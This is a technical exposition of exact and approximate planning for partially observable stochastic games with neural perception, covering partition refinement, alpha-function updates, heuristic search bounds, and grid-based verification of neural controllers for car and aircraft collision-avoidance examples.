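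An observation is a local state together with a percept. For each action a, the proof assigns one old alpha-function to every observation o that may follow. This function represents the plan the agent will follow after seeing o.

1. Cut the partition of the chosen alpha-function along the percept boundaries, so that each region has a single observation. Define a new function that equals the alpha-function on states that produce o and is 0 on all others. It is constant on every region, because all states in a region either produce o or do not.
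2. Take the preimage partition of the result, which exists by assumption. Two states in the same region of the preimage partition have the same probability of moving into each region from step 1.
3. For a state s, compute the expected value of the function from step 1 after action a. This is a sum over regions of the probability of moving there times the function's constant value there. Neither factor changes as s varies within a region of the preimage partition, so the expected value is constant on that region. Call it g(s).
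4. Add the immediate reward for a to β times the sum of the functions g for all observations. Each term is constant on the regions of a finite partition. Intersecting these partitions gives a finite partition on which the whole sum is constant, and the sum is a new piecewise constant alpha-function.
5. Repeat this for every action and every choice of old alpha-functions. There are finitely many combinations, and the updated value of a belief is the maximum of the resulting averages.

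The last step relies on two operations cancelling. The Bellman update multiplies the value of each possible new belief by the probability of the observation that leads to it. The agent divides by the same probability when it computes that belief, so that the belief's probabilities sum to one. Together, they leave the average of g under the old belief, so the planner can work with functions on states instead of computing a separate value for each of the infinitely many beliefs.

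In the car example, suppose a crash has a reward of −1,000, drop the bonus of 100, and take β = 0.8. With one round to go, the alpha-function for "advance" is 0 below 3 and −1,000 from 3 to 4, and the one for "stay" is 0 everywhere on the road. Suppose the plan is to advance in the first round, then in the second to advance after "far" and stay after "near". In step 1, the function for "far" is −1,000 between 3 and 3.3 and 0 elsewhere, and the function for "near" is 0 everywhere. Since the car advances by 1, the preimage partition in step 2 has edges at 2 and 2.3. The new alpha-function is therefore 0.8 × (−1,000) = −800 from 2 to 2.3, and 0 at every other position below 3. From 3 onwards, the first move causes a crash, so the value is −1,000.

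Step 1 fails if a region mixes percepts. If the grid cell from 3 to 4 is a single region, the function for "far" is −1,000 on one part of it and 0 on the other, so the planner has no single value to use in step 3. A planner that uses the midpoint treats the whole cell as "near" and computes a value of 0 for every position from 2 to 3, but at 2.1 the plan actually leads to a loss of 800. The stored number no longer matches the plan's actual value, so there is no longer a reason to trust its average as a lower bound.

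Step 1 holds when a whole region shares one percept, but it can also hold when a region mixes two. Treating a mixed region as a unit does no harm if the agent continues with the same plan after both percepts and that plan has the same value throughout the region. The planner cannot rely on this in advance, because different beliefs call for different plans after the same percept. Separating the percepts from the start makes step 1 valid for every plan.

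Repeating the update brings the values as close to the optimum as desired. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most β, so with β = 0.8 an initial error of 5,000 falls below 0.1 after 49 updates. Even with closure, however, the number of alpha-functions can grow very quickly. With k old alpha-functions, the update can produce as many as (number of actions) × k^(number of observations) new ones. The parking example has five actions, and its two local states and 16 percepts make 32 observations. Starting from one alpha-function, the first update gives up to five, and the second up to 5 × 5³², or about 10²³. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the full update as a theoretical foundation. Their practical algorithm adds one alpha-function at a time, for beliefs that matter to the initial belief.

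### Why the same percept can have different values

In the worked example, positions 2.1 and 2.5 both produce "far", but the plan is worth −800 at 2.1 and 0 at 2.5 because the percepts differ one step later, at 3.1 and 3.5. The percept partition separates states only by what the agent perceives now. Its preimage partition also separates them by what the agent will perceive after the next action, and taking the preimage again extends this by one more round.

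This happens even with perfect perception. In their paper on two-agent games, Yan and colleagues consider two vehicles in the parking area, with a perfect localiser that rounds each vehicle's position to a 4 by 4 grid. The vehicles move half a unit per round. The x-coordinates 0.3 and 0.7 are in the same column, but a vehicle moving right from them reaches 0.8 and 1.2, which are in different columns. The partition therefore had to become finer than the percepts, and their computation settled on an 8 by 8 grid for each vehicle. This gives 4,096 combinations of regions for each local state, compared with 256 combinations of percepts.

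Refinement may never stop. Consider a state x between 0 and 1 that doubles in every round and loses its whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. The agent perceives "high" and earns 1 if x is at least one half, and otherwise perceives "low" and earns nothing. The value function needs two regions with one round to go, four with two, eight with three, and the number keeps doubling. If x starts at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent earns a single reward in the first, second, third or later round respectively, and the discounted totals 1, β, β² and so on are all different. The value over infinitely many rounds therefore takes infinitely many values and is not piecewise constant on any finite partition, although the example satisfies all the assumptions. Yan and colleagues point out that the optimal value function may not be piecewise constant, and their theorem guarantees a finite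 description after any finite number of updates but not in the limit.

### Comparison with bisimulation

Bisimulation is computer science's classical criterion for when a model may treat two states as one. A partition is a bisimulation if any two states in the same region have the same observation, available actions and rewards, and if, for every action, the probability of entering any given region of the partition is the same from both states. Two such states match now and after any number of rounds. Model minimisation, which Dean and Givan published in 1997, merges states on this principle, and Feng and colleagues cite it as their work's precedent in problems with finitely many states.

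The condition of Yan and colleagues is weaker because it involves two partitions. States in the same region of the preimage partition must have the same chance of reaching each region of a second partition, which describes the situation one round later, but they may behave differently after that. A partition is a bisimulation if it has one percept per region and serves as its own preimage partition. The car's eight intervals and a ninth region for crashed cars form a bisimulation, because each action, advancing or staying, takes all positions in an interval to the same region.

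A finite bisimulation, where one exists, simplifies planning because states in the same region produce the same percepts with the same probabilities under any plan. The value of a belief then depends only on how much probability it gives to each region. For the car, nine numbers replace a probability distribution over a continuous road, and the planner could use an ordinary solver for finite POMDPs. The doubling example has no finite bisimulation, because any two different starting points eventually produce different percepts. The weaker condition still allows exact planning there for any fixed number of rounds, which is the main advantage of building the partition update by update.

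A planner might also merge regions that have the same value to save computation. Feng and colleagues did this and noted that merged states may then have different probabilities over future events. Their values stay correct because the rover knows its state and only the stored value enters the next update. With partial observation, merging can cause an error. In the car example, the alpha-function for "stay" is 0 on both sides of 3.3, but a planner that merged the two sides would lose the boundary it needs in step 1. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* lists merging adjacent polyhedra as a possible improvement, but this would have to preserve the percept boundaries.

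### Planning with the full state and planning with percepts

The 2022 game already includes neural perception, but Yan and colleagues assume that both agents can base their decisions on the full state. The percepts still matter because they determine which actions are available, how each agent's local state changes and, in the parking example, the rewards. A region with mixed percepts could therefore contain both states where parking is possible and states where it is not, so the planner could not analyse one state and apply the result to the rest.

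Full observability makes the mathematics much simpler. The value is a function of the state, so the planner stores one piecewise constant function and needs no beliefs or alpha-functions. In each update, it picks one state per region and solves a small game there, in which both agents choose actions at the same time and may randomise. The proof of closure follows steps 2 to 4 above, then uses the fact that states with the same payoff table have the same game value. An additional measurability condition on the movement ensures that expected rewards are well defined and that the game has a value.

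The drawback is that a strategy from this model may be impossible to carry out with percepts alone. Suppose the car has one move left, with a bonus of 100 and a crash penalty of 1,000, and is equally likely to be at 2.5 or 3.1. A planner that sees the state advances from 2.5 and stays at 3.1, for an average of 50. An agent that perceives only "far" must do the same thing in both positions. Advancing earns −450 on average and staying earns 0, so the best average it can get is 0. The planner's 50 is an upper limit on what this agent can achieve, and the planner's strategy doesn't specify what the agent should do after perceiving "far". Yan and colleagues present the fully observable game as a step towards the harder problem.

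The 2023 single-agent model closes this gap by restricting the agent to policies based on its observations, which requires beliefs and alpha-functions. The one-sided game then adds an opponent again. At the pedestrian crossing, the vehicle sees only its percept, while the pedestrian knows the full state and everything the vehicle has observed. This is a worst-case assumption about the pedestrian, but it also avoids nested beliefs. If both sides had partial information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on, whereas a fully informed pedestrian can reconstruct the vehicle's belief. The vehicle does not see what the pedestrian does, so it has to assume a strategy for the pedestrian in order to update its belief.

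*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* proves closure for this game as well. The proof must also account for the pedestrian, who picks the worst action for the vehicle in each state. For a fixed choice by the vehicle, each of the pedestrian's finitely many actions gives a piecewise constant function, and the minimum of these functions is piecewise constant on the intersection of their partitions. The theorem covers only games that have a value, meaning that it doesn't matter which side commits to its strategy first. A game with uncountably many states may not have a value. The paper assumes that the one-sided game has one, whereas the 2022 paper proves this for the fully observable game.

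## How that partition is refined while the plan is computed

The percept partition of the car's road has two regions, "far" from 0 to 3.3 and "near" from 3.3 to 4. The planner refines it by working backwards from the points where the result of a move changes. The car advances by 1, so it lands on 3.3 from 2.3 and reaches the end of the road from 3. Cutting at 2.3 and 3 gives four regions. Moving these cuts back another step adds cuts at 1.3 and 2, for six regions, and a third step adds 0.3 and 1, for eight. A fourth step would give only 0, already the edge of the road, and −0.7, outside it, so the refinement stops.

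Each step classifies more starting positions as safe or fatal for the car that advances when it perceives "far" and stays when it perceives "near". A region is safe if the car stays there, or if every point in it leads into a single safe region. It is fatal if every point leads off the road or into a single fatal region.

| Steps pulled back | Regions | New cuts | Safe | Fatal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
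| 0 | 2 | 3.3 | 17.5% | 0% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.3 and 3 | 35% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.3 and 2 | 52.5% | 15% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.3 and 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

No row contains a false verdict. After one step, the verdicts place the share of safe starts between 35 and 92.5 per cent, and after three steps they give the exact share of 70 per cent. The midpoint grid of width 1/4 gave 75 per cent and left no cells undecided, so an engineer would have had no sign of the error.

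Yan and colleagues' algorithm cuts regions while it computes values, and only where the plan under consideration requires it. For the car, the partition could be finished before planning, but they argue that this does not work in general because two states in the same region may still differ in what happens many rounds later. Another option is to list every state that the agent can reach from its initial belief within some number of rounds, but that list can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, and it is infinite if the initial belief covers an interval.

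### The update, step by step

Yan and colleagues call their procedure the image-split-preimage-product backup. It takes a region with a single percept and local state, an action, and, for each possible next observation, the alpha-function of the plan the agent would then follow. It returns smaller regions with one value each. The procedure treats random movement as a choice among finitely many deterministic outcomes with fixed probabilities.

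Suppose the road is wet and "advance" moves the car by 1 with probability 0.8 and by 1.1 with probability 0.2. A crash has a reward of −1,000 and ends the run. β is 0.8, and two moves remain. The plan is to advance now, then advance again after "far" or stay after "near". With one move left, the alpha-function for "advance" is 0 below 2.9, −200 from 2.9 to 3, where only the longer step causes a crash, and −1,000 from 3 onwards. The alpha-function for "stay" is 0 everywhere on the road. The planner updates the "far" region, from 0 to 3.3, as follows.

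1. **Image.** Move the whole region forward under one outcome. A step of 1 takes it to the interval from 1 to 4.3.
2. **Split.** Cut the image wherever the percept changes, which gives "far" from 1 to 3.3, "near" from 3.3 to 4, and a crashed part beyond 4. Then cut each piece along the edges of the alpha-function that applies to it. After "far" the plan is to advance, so that piece gets cuts at 2.9 and 3. After "near" the plan is to stay, which has the same value everywhere and needs no cut.
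3. **Preimage.** Pull the pieces back to where they came from. Subtracting 1 puts the cuts at 1.9, 2, 2.3 and 3.
4. **Product.** Repeat the first three steps for every other outcome and for every local state that the agent may enter, and intersect the results. The step of 1.1 contributes cuts at 1.8, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.9. Then intersect with the partition for the immediate reward, whose edges at 2.9 and 3 are already there.
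5. **Value.** Pick one state from each piece. Add its immediate reward to β times the average of the alpha-values at the points where it may land.

The "far" region now consists of eight pieces.

| Position now | After a step of 1 | After a step of 1.1 | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.8 | far, 0 | far, 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 to 1.9 | far, 0 | far, −200 | −32 |
| 1.9 to 2 | far, −200 | far, −1,000 | −288 |
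| 2 to 2.2 | far, −1,000 | far, −1,000 | −800 |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | far, −1,000 | near, 0 | −640 |
| 2.3 to 2.9 | near, 0 | near, 0 | 0 |
| 2.9 to 3 | near, 0 | crash | −200 |
| 3 to 3.3 | crash | crash | −1,000 |

For the third piece, the planner might pick the state 1.95. From there the car lands at 2.95 with probability 0.8 and at 3.05 with probability 0.2, so the value is 0.8 × (0.8 × (−200) + 0.2 × (−1,000)) = −288. Any other state in the piece would give the same value, because all of them earn the same immediate reward and reach the same regions with the same probabilities. Yan and colleagues prove that this holds for every piece the procedure returns. Their software also records which region each piece leads to, so it does not have to search all the stored polyhedra for the landing point.

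Their own illustration starts with a single region, from which an action leads to one area with probability 0.4 and to another with probability 0.6. Three rewards, 5, 10 and 20, apply in different parts of these areas. The first outcome can therefore contribute 2, 4 or 8 to the average, and the second 3, 6 or 12. After the planner has pulled everything back and intersected it, each piece has one of these values:

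| | Second outcome earns 5 | Second outcome earns 10 | Second outcome earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome earns 5 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| First outcome earns 10 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| First outcome earns 20 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

The shapes of the regions determine which of the nine combinations occur. Suppose the starting region is the interval from 0 to 1, the first outcome adds 2 to the position, and the second adds 2.6. Let the reward be 5 below 2.7, 10 from 2.7 to 3.2, and 20 above that. The first outcome then requires a cut at 0.7, and the second requires cuts at 0.1 and 0.6. These cuts make four pieces, with values of 5, 8, 14 and 16. This example ignores discounting and uses rewards where the wet-road example used the old alpha-values.

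### Why extra cuts do no harm

The preimage step only cuts up the region that the update started with, so each piece keeps that region's percept. Most of the cuts on the wet road don't mark a change in the current label. The network returns "far" on both sides of 1.8, and the planner cuts there because the longer step from 1.8 leads to 2.9, where a further advance becomes risky. Adding unnecessary cuts wouldn't change the average. If a region has the value −800 and the belief gives it probability 0.5, it contributes −400 to the average. Cutting it into parts with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 gives −240 and −160, which still add up to −400. An engineer could lay a regular grid over the percept partition without invalidating the proof, as long as the cut at 3.3 stayed in place, but the planner would have more regions to store and process.

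In the parking example, Yan and colleagues plotted the regions at several stages of the computation. The first alpha-functions had the structure of the percept partition, and all later ones refined it. The new cuts appeared in the regions containing the positions the search had visited.

### What the agent knows

The agent does not observe the fine partition, which describes what the planner can calculate about each position. On the dry road, where every step is exactly 1, the agent perceives "far" on both sides of 3, so it cannot follow a rule such as "stay if you are between 3 and 3.3, otherwise advance".

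A policy therefore assigns an action to each belief. To compare plans, the agent averages the values the planner has calculated for the regions, weighted by its belief.

Suppose the dry-road agent believes it is between 2 and 3, with all positions equally likely. The plan from the wet road is worth −800 from 2 to 2.3 and 0 from 2.3 to 3, so its average is 0.3 × (−800) = −240. A second plan, advancing once and then staying whatever the percept, is worth 0. The agent prefers the second plan, although it does not know which region it is in.

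Beliefs also let the agent use its history. If it knows it started between 0 and 1, then after three moves it must be between 3 and 4, and it can stay there even if the network returns "far". With this policy the car never crashes. The 70 per cent figure applies to the fixed rule that looks only at the latest label.

A computer also needs a finite description of the belief, and Yan and colleagues use two. One is the particle-based belief, a finite set of weighted points. Updating it takes only simple sums, but the true position may not be among the points. Suppose the agent's particles are at 2.1 and 2.2 while the car is at 2.5. After one move the agent perceives "near", but the particles, now at 3.1 and 3.2, are both incompatible with that percept, so the belief has no states left.

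A region-based belief spreads probability evenly over each of finitely many regions. To update it, the agent moves each region forward and cuts it by percept, as the planner does, then rescales the pieces that match what it perceives. For example, a belief over the interval from 2 to 3 moves to the interval from 3 to 4, and perceiving "near" narrows it to the interval from 3.3 to 4. This works only if movement keeps an even distribution even, at least piece by piece. Shifting all positions by 1 keeps it even, as does halving all distances, which doubles the density everywhere. Moving each position x to x² does not, because it crowds positions near 0 together more than those near 1. Yan and colleagues require the Jacobian determinant of each movement's inverse to be constant on each of finitely many regions. This determinant measures how much a mapping stretches or compresses space around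 each point.

### Why the planner searches instead of computing every plan

The closure theorem in the previous section allows exact value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update for all beliefs at once. However, the number of alpha-functions grows exponentially with the number of observations. In the aircraft model, which has 15 actions and 324 combinations of local state and percept, the second update can produce 15^325 alpha-functions.

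Finite POMDPs have the same difficulty. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2004) notes that the number of vectors, the finite counterpart of alpha-functions, grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and that removing the useless ones also takes a lot of computation. Planners therefore turned to point-based methods, which improve the value function only at selected beliefs that the agent can reach. According to *Neural Value Iteration* (2026), most state-of-the-art solvers that plan in advance still work this way. That paper replaces the vectors with neural networks, because a vector needs one entry for every state, which is unmanageable in very large models.

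Yan and colleagues adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a point-based method that Smith and Simmons introduced for finite POMDPs in 2004. The adapted version, neuro-symbolic HSVI (NS-HSVI), keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief and improves both at the beliefs that matter most to the initial one.

### The lower and upper bounds

The lower bound at a belief is the highest average that any stored alpha-function gives there. At the start there is only one function, a constant. Its value is the most the agent would earn by repeating a single action forever if it received that action's worst reward every time. In the parking example without an obstacle, this value is 0.

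To improve the lower bound at a belief, the planner chooses the action that is best there under the current bound. For each observation that may follow, it also chooses the stored alpha-function that is best for the resulting belief. These choices select one plan from the enormous number that exact value iteration would generate. The planner then runs the image-split-preimage-product procedure only on the regions of the percept partition that have positive probability under the belief. To save computation, it assigns L, the lowest value the model allows, everywhere else. It stores the resulting alpha-function only if it raises the bound at this belief.

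The planner builds the new alpha-function for one belief, but like any alpha-function, it gives a lower bound at every belief. It can also raise the bound at beliefs the search has not visited, because the update assigns values to whole regions, not just to the points in the belief.

The upper bound is computed from stored pairs of a belief and a number at least as high as that belief's value. The value function is convex, so the value of a mixture of beliefs is at most the same mixture of their values. This is because an agent that learned which of the mixed beliefs was correct could do at least as well as one that did not. If the stored numbers for two beliefs are 100 and 0, an even mixture of those beliefs is worth at most 50.

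With finitely many states, a planner can store one pair for each state and write every belief as a mixture of stored beliefs, but no finite collection of beliefs is enough when there are uncountably many states. Yan and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the difference between a belief and a mixture of stored ones. By their continuity bound, the penalty must be at least U − L, the range of possible values, multiplied by the share of probability that the two distributions place differently. In the parking example without an obstacle, U − L is 5,000, so a mixture that differs from the belief in 1 per cent of its probability has a penalty of at least 50. The upper bound is the lowest possible sum of a mixture's value and its penalty. For particle-based beliefs, Yan and colleagues use a somewhat larger penalty so that a linear program can find this minimum.

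To improve the upper bound at a belief, the planner performs one Bellman update there, using the current upper bound to value the beliefs that may follow. Because those values are never too low, the result is also an upper bound, and the planner stores the belief and its new value as a pair. Adding pairs can only lower the upper bound, and adding alpha-functions can only raise the lower bound.

### Which belief comes next

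Each pass of the search starts at the initial belief and follows one possible course of events. At every belief along the way, the planner chooses the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is the best one, the pass improves the bounds at beliefs the agent will reach. If its upper bound was too high, exploring the action lowers that bound until another action takes its place. If the planner chose by the lower bound instead, a good action it had never explored could keep a low value indefinitely.

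The planner then chooses which observation to follow. For each one, it takes the gap between the bounds at the resulting belief, subtracts the gap it can tolerate there, and multiplies the excess by the observation's probability. It follows the observation with the largest product. Suppose "far" has probability 0.9 and leaves an excess gap of 10, while "near" has probability 0.1 and leaves an excess gap of 50. The products are 9 and 5, so the search continues with "far". If several actions tie under the upper bound, the planner compares the products for all of them and follows the action and observation with the largest, which Yan and colleagues found worked better in practice.

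The planner can tolerate a wider gap between the bounds at later rounds, because discounting multiplies the effect of an error t rounds ahead on the initial value by βᵗ. The tolerated gap there is ε/βᵗ, where ε is the accuracy required at the initial belief. With β = 0.8 and ε = 0.001, the tolerance is about 0.009 after ten rounds. If the bounds start 5,000 apart, the tolerance exceeds the gap after 70 rounds, so no pass can go deeper. When a pass reaches a belief whose gap is small enough, the planner returns along the same path and updates each belief again, which carries improvements from later rounds back to the start.

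### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Yan and colleagues prove that the search brings the bounds at the initial belief within ε of each other after finitely many steps. The agent can then get within ε of the optimal value by choosing, in each round, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted lower bound for the beliefs that may come next. To do this, it needs the stored alpha-functions and must update its belief as it moves.

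The proof builds on Smith's 2007 analysis of HSVI for finite POMDPs. It uses the facts that updates never make either bound worse, that each action leads from a state to finitely many next states, and that β is below 1. For finite POMDPs, Smith's analysis also gives an advance limit on the number of iterations. Yan and colleagues give no such limit, because the number of beliefs to update depends on where the agent starts and changes as the search proceeds. The theorem does not guarantee that the bounds are close at other beliefs, many of which the search never visits.

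For particle-based beliefs, the algorithm computes every quantity it needs exactly, so the theorem applies to any initial belief of this kind. Region-based beliefs are harder to handle because computing the exact upper bound would require many intersections between regions. The software instead approximates the bound using the area where the belief's regions overlap most heavily. Yan and colleagues prove that this approximation is exact for a belief with a single region, and that for a belief with several it is still an upper bound, provided that the belief is denser throughout this area than the mixture of stored beliefs the planner compares it with.

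## The second view: keep a regular grid and allow every percept a cell can produce

A grid gives false guarantees when the planner assigns each cell only the percept at its midpoint. The planner can keep the grid and instead compute every percept that the network can produce somewhere in a cell. Its model then lets the agent receive any of these percepts anywhere in that cell. A proof about this model covers every combination of percepts, including the one that occurs in the real system, so it holds wherever the grid lies relative to the percept boundaries. A cell that straddles a boundary adds behaviour to the model that the real system does not have. The planner may therefore fail to prove that a safe start is safe, but it will never declare an unsafe start safe.

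In the car example, the network returns "far" below 3.3 and "near" from 3.3 on. With cells of width 1, the cell from 3 to 4 has both percepts, so the model lets a car there either stay or drive off the road. Every other cell leads to this one, so the planner certifies no starts as safe. With width 1/2, the cell from 3.5 to 4 has only "near". The planner can certify as safe this cell and the ones that lead into it, which begin at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. It can also certify a start as fatal if every run of the model from there ends in a crash.

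| Cell width | Cell with both percepts | Certified safe | Certified fatal | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 3 to 3.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 3.25 to 3.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1/8 | 3.25 to 3.375 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1/16 | 3.25 to 3.3125 | 68.75% | 25% | 6.25% |

The true share of safe starts is 70 per cent, and the certified share does not exceed it in any row. At width 1/4, where the midpoint grid wrongly declared 75 per cent of starts safe, the grid with sets of percepts certifies 50 per cent. It leaves 25 per cent undecided, and the engineer can see which ones. Halving the cell width halves the undecided share, because one cell in each unit of road is undecided. It never reverses an earlier verdict.

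The same repair works for bounds on value. For each cell, the planner stores the lowest value that any of the cell's percepts would give, so the average under a belief remains a lower bound. The earlier plan, which advances and then advances again after "far" or stays after "near", is worth −240 for a belief spread evenly from 2 to 3. The midpoint grid gave it a value of 0, which was too high. With sets of percepts and cells of width 1, the cell from 3 to 4 gets −1,000, so the cell from 2 to 3 gets −800 after discounting. This is a valid lower bound but a poor estimate.

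### Why a proof about the model covers the real system

A finite model is a sound abstraction if it includes every behaviour of the real system. The usual proof uses a simulation relation, which links each real state to one or more states of the model. Here it links a position to the cell that contains it. Whenever the real system can move from x to x′, the model must be able to move from any state linked to x to some state linked to x′. By applying this condition at each step, we can match every real run to a run of the model. So if no run of the model enters a cell that contains an unsafe state, no real run reaches an unsafe state.

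The midpoint grid violates this condition. The real car moves from 3.1 to 4.1, but the model has no move from the cell between 3 and 4 to the crashed state. Adding "far" to that cell's percepts supplies the missing move.

A simulation relation is enough to check a policy that is already fixed. Designing a controller on the model is harder, because the controller must later work with the information it gets from the real system. Control theorists often use an alternating simulation relation for this. For every input the controller may choose in the model, there must be a real input whose results all match results in the model. However, that real input may depend on the exact state. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) shows that the relation is therefore not enough when the controller sees only a quantised state (one of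 finitely many symbols). In one of its examples, two states share a symbol. Input 1 takes the first state to a third one and input 0 leaves it where it is, while for the second state the inputs have the opposite effects. An alternating simulation relation holds because a suitable input exists for each state, but a controller that reads only the shared symbol can't tell which input to use.

Their feedback refinement relation rules this out with two conditions. Any input available in a model state must be available in every real state linked to it. If that input can take a linked real state to x′, the model must also allow a move to every model state linked to x′. Reissig and colleagues prove that any controller designed for the model then works on the real system when it receives only symbols. They also prove the converse, that if every controller that can run on the model carries over in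 this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. The finished controller needs only a lookup from states to symbols. With the older relations, it has to contain the whole abstraction, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

For a grid, the second condition requires a cell's successors to include every cell that the set of possible next states touches. The condition also covers measurement error. If a sensor can be wrong by 0.05, a car at 3.28 may receive the symbol for either side of 3.3. Reissig and colleagues let such a state have both symbols and require the controller to work with either.

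A percept is a quantised measurement, so the perception function itself can link states to symbols. The car's model then has only "far", "near" and the crashed state, and advancing from "far" can lead to any of the three. A grid gives a more precise model, but a controller designed on it chooses an action for each cell. The agent doesn't perceive which cell it is in, so it would have to keep track of the cells it may be in, much as Yan and colleagues' agents maintain a belief. The studies of neural networks described below avoid this difficulty because they check an already fixed policy.

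### Finding the percepts in a cell

To find a cell's percepts, a verifier needs bounds on the network's scores over the whole cell. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before it. In the small network from the first section, the score for "far" is max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and the score for "near" is always 1. Over the cell from −0.6 to 0.6, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.6, so the method computes an upper bound of 1.2 for their sum. This is above 1, so the method adds "far" to the cell's percepts. But the two neurons are never active together, so the sum is |x|, which is at most 0.6 in this cell. The extra percept makes the model less precise but leaves it sound. Cutting the cell at 0 removes it, since only one neuron can be active in each half.

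Other tools account for such dependencies. Reluval propagates symbolic formulas in terms of the inputs through the network and splits the cell where these formulas are too loose. Reluplex searches for an input that satisfies given constraints, such as "this point is in the cell and the advisory there is to climb".

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used Reluval in an early application of the cell-by-cell approach. Their VerticalCAS system has the same three inputs and nine advisories as the aircraft example in the first section. They assumed the other aircraft flew level, divided the inputs into 653,600 cells, and made the cells smaller where the aircraft were close in altitude. Finding every advisory each of the nine networks could give in each cell took more than 52 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor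 time.

They then computed which cells the aircraft could reach. Starting from all cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, they applied every advisory possible in each cell and added every cell that the resulting states touched. They repeated this until the set stopped changing or contained a near collision, defined as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. They first assumed a single acceleration for each advisory except "clear of conflict", which still allowed the pilot up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction. The aircraft were then always at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation ran out. When they widened all these limits by 5 feet per second squared, the proof still held, although the minimum vertical separation fell to 101 feet. The proof failed when they widened the limits by 6 feet per second squared.

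Their second system, HorizontalCAS, gives turning advice. The curved regions that kept Yan and colleagues from handling this system are less of a problem here, because a grid only requires a box that contains all the possible next states. Curves therefore reduce precision but don't prevent a proof. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HorizontalCAS avoids near collisions if both aircraft follow fixed turn rates. The proof used 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

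### Adding probabilities

This kind of reachability analysis counts a near collision as a failure however unlikely it is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper limit on its probability instead. They assume that each action has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities pᵢ. The limit for a cell c that is not already unsafe is

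P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′).

The first maximum is over the actions that the network can choose somewhere in c. The second is over the cells c′ that outcome i can reach from c. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe region has P = 1.

On the wet road from the previous section, "advance" moves the car by 1 with probability 0.8 and by 1.1 with probability 0.2. Suppose the cells have width 1/2 and the car advances after "far" and stays after "near". From the cell between 2.5 and 3, the shorter step always leads to a cell where the car stops. The longer step leads to positions from 3.6 to 4.1, some of which are off the road, so the cell gets a limit of 0.2 on its crash probability. Within this cell, the true probability is 0.2 from 2.9 onwards and zero below 2.9. The cell from 3 to 3.5 gets a limit of 1 because it can produce both percepts and advancing from it is always fatal, although a car between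 3.3 and 3.5 actually stays where it is. Katz and colleagues separate these two sources of error. The first comes from treating every position in a cell as if it led to the worst next cell, and the second from treating every position as if it produced the worst percept.

Some networks output a probability for each action, and the action is then sampled. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) models these networks with an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If a network's probability of advancing varies from 0.2 to 0.6 across a cell, the transition gets that range. Solving the model gives the largest probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, over all choices of transition and all probabilities within the ranges. Bacci and Parker prove that this value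 is at least as high as the true probability of failure from every real state in the cell.

To find the ranges, they describe the network by linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU neuron, and compute each action's highest and lowest scores over the cell. They convert these scores into limits on the probabilities and split the cell until its widest range is below a chosen threshold.

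Ranges can also represent the continuous noise that rules out an exact finite partition. Suppose the car's step is equally likely to be any length between 0.9 and 1.1. From positions between 2.25 and 2.3, its chance of landing at 3.3 or beyond is between 25 and 50 per cent, and an interval model can store that range. Bacci and Parker's models allow only finitely many next states, but Bacci and Parker cite earlier interval models of systems with continuous noise. Ranges do not help with the percept of a deterministic classifier. The car advances with probability 1 on one side of the classifier's boundary and 0 on the other, so the range for any cell the boundary crosses is 0 to 1.

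### Which cells to split

A uniform grid wastes most of its cells on areas where the percept is constant. Katz and colleagues start with one cell that covers the whole space and split a cell only if the network can choose several actions in it. On the car's road, eight successive halvings around 3.3 produce nine cells, the smallest 1/64 wide, whereas a uniform grid of that width has 256. (The planner still has to cut the cells further back to follow the car's movement.)

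They also reduce calls to the verifier by first running the network at each cell's corners. If the corners disagree, the cell has several actions, so the algorithm splits it without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions where neighbouring corners differ. If the corners agree, the verifier still has to check the interior. On a version of VerticalCAS with the other aircraft's climb rate fixed, a uniform grid took 235.5 seconds, splitting every dimension took 21.9 seconds, and using the corners took 5.5 seconds. With all four inputs, using the corners took 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 seconds for the uniform grid.

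Many boundary cells have no effect on safety, so splitting all of them is also wasteful. Counterexample-guided refinement splits only the cells that block a proof. It relies on model checking, which explores every run of a finite model. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, model checking either confirms that the property always holds or returns a run that violates it, called a counterexample. If the real system can follow that run, the danger is real. If it cannot, the planner splits the cell where the run diverges from the real behaviour and checks the model again.

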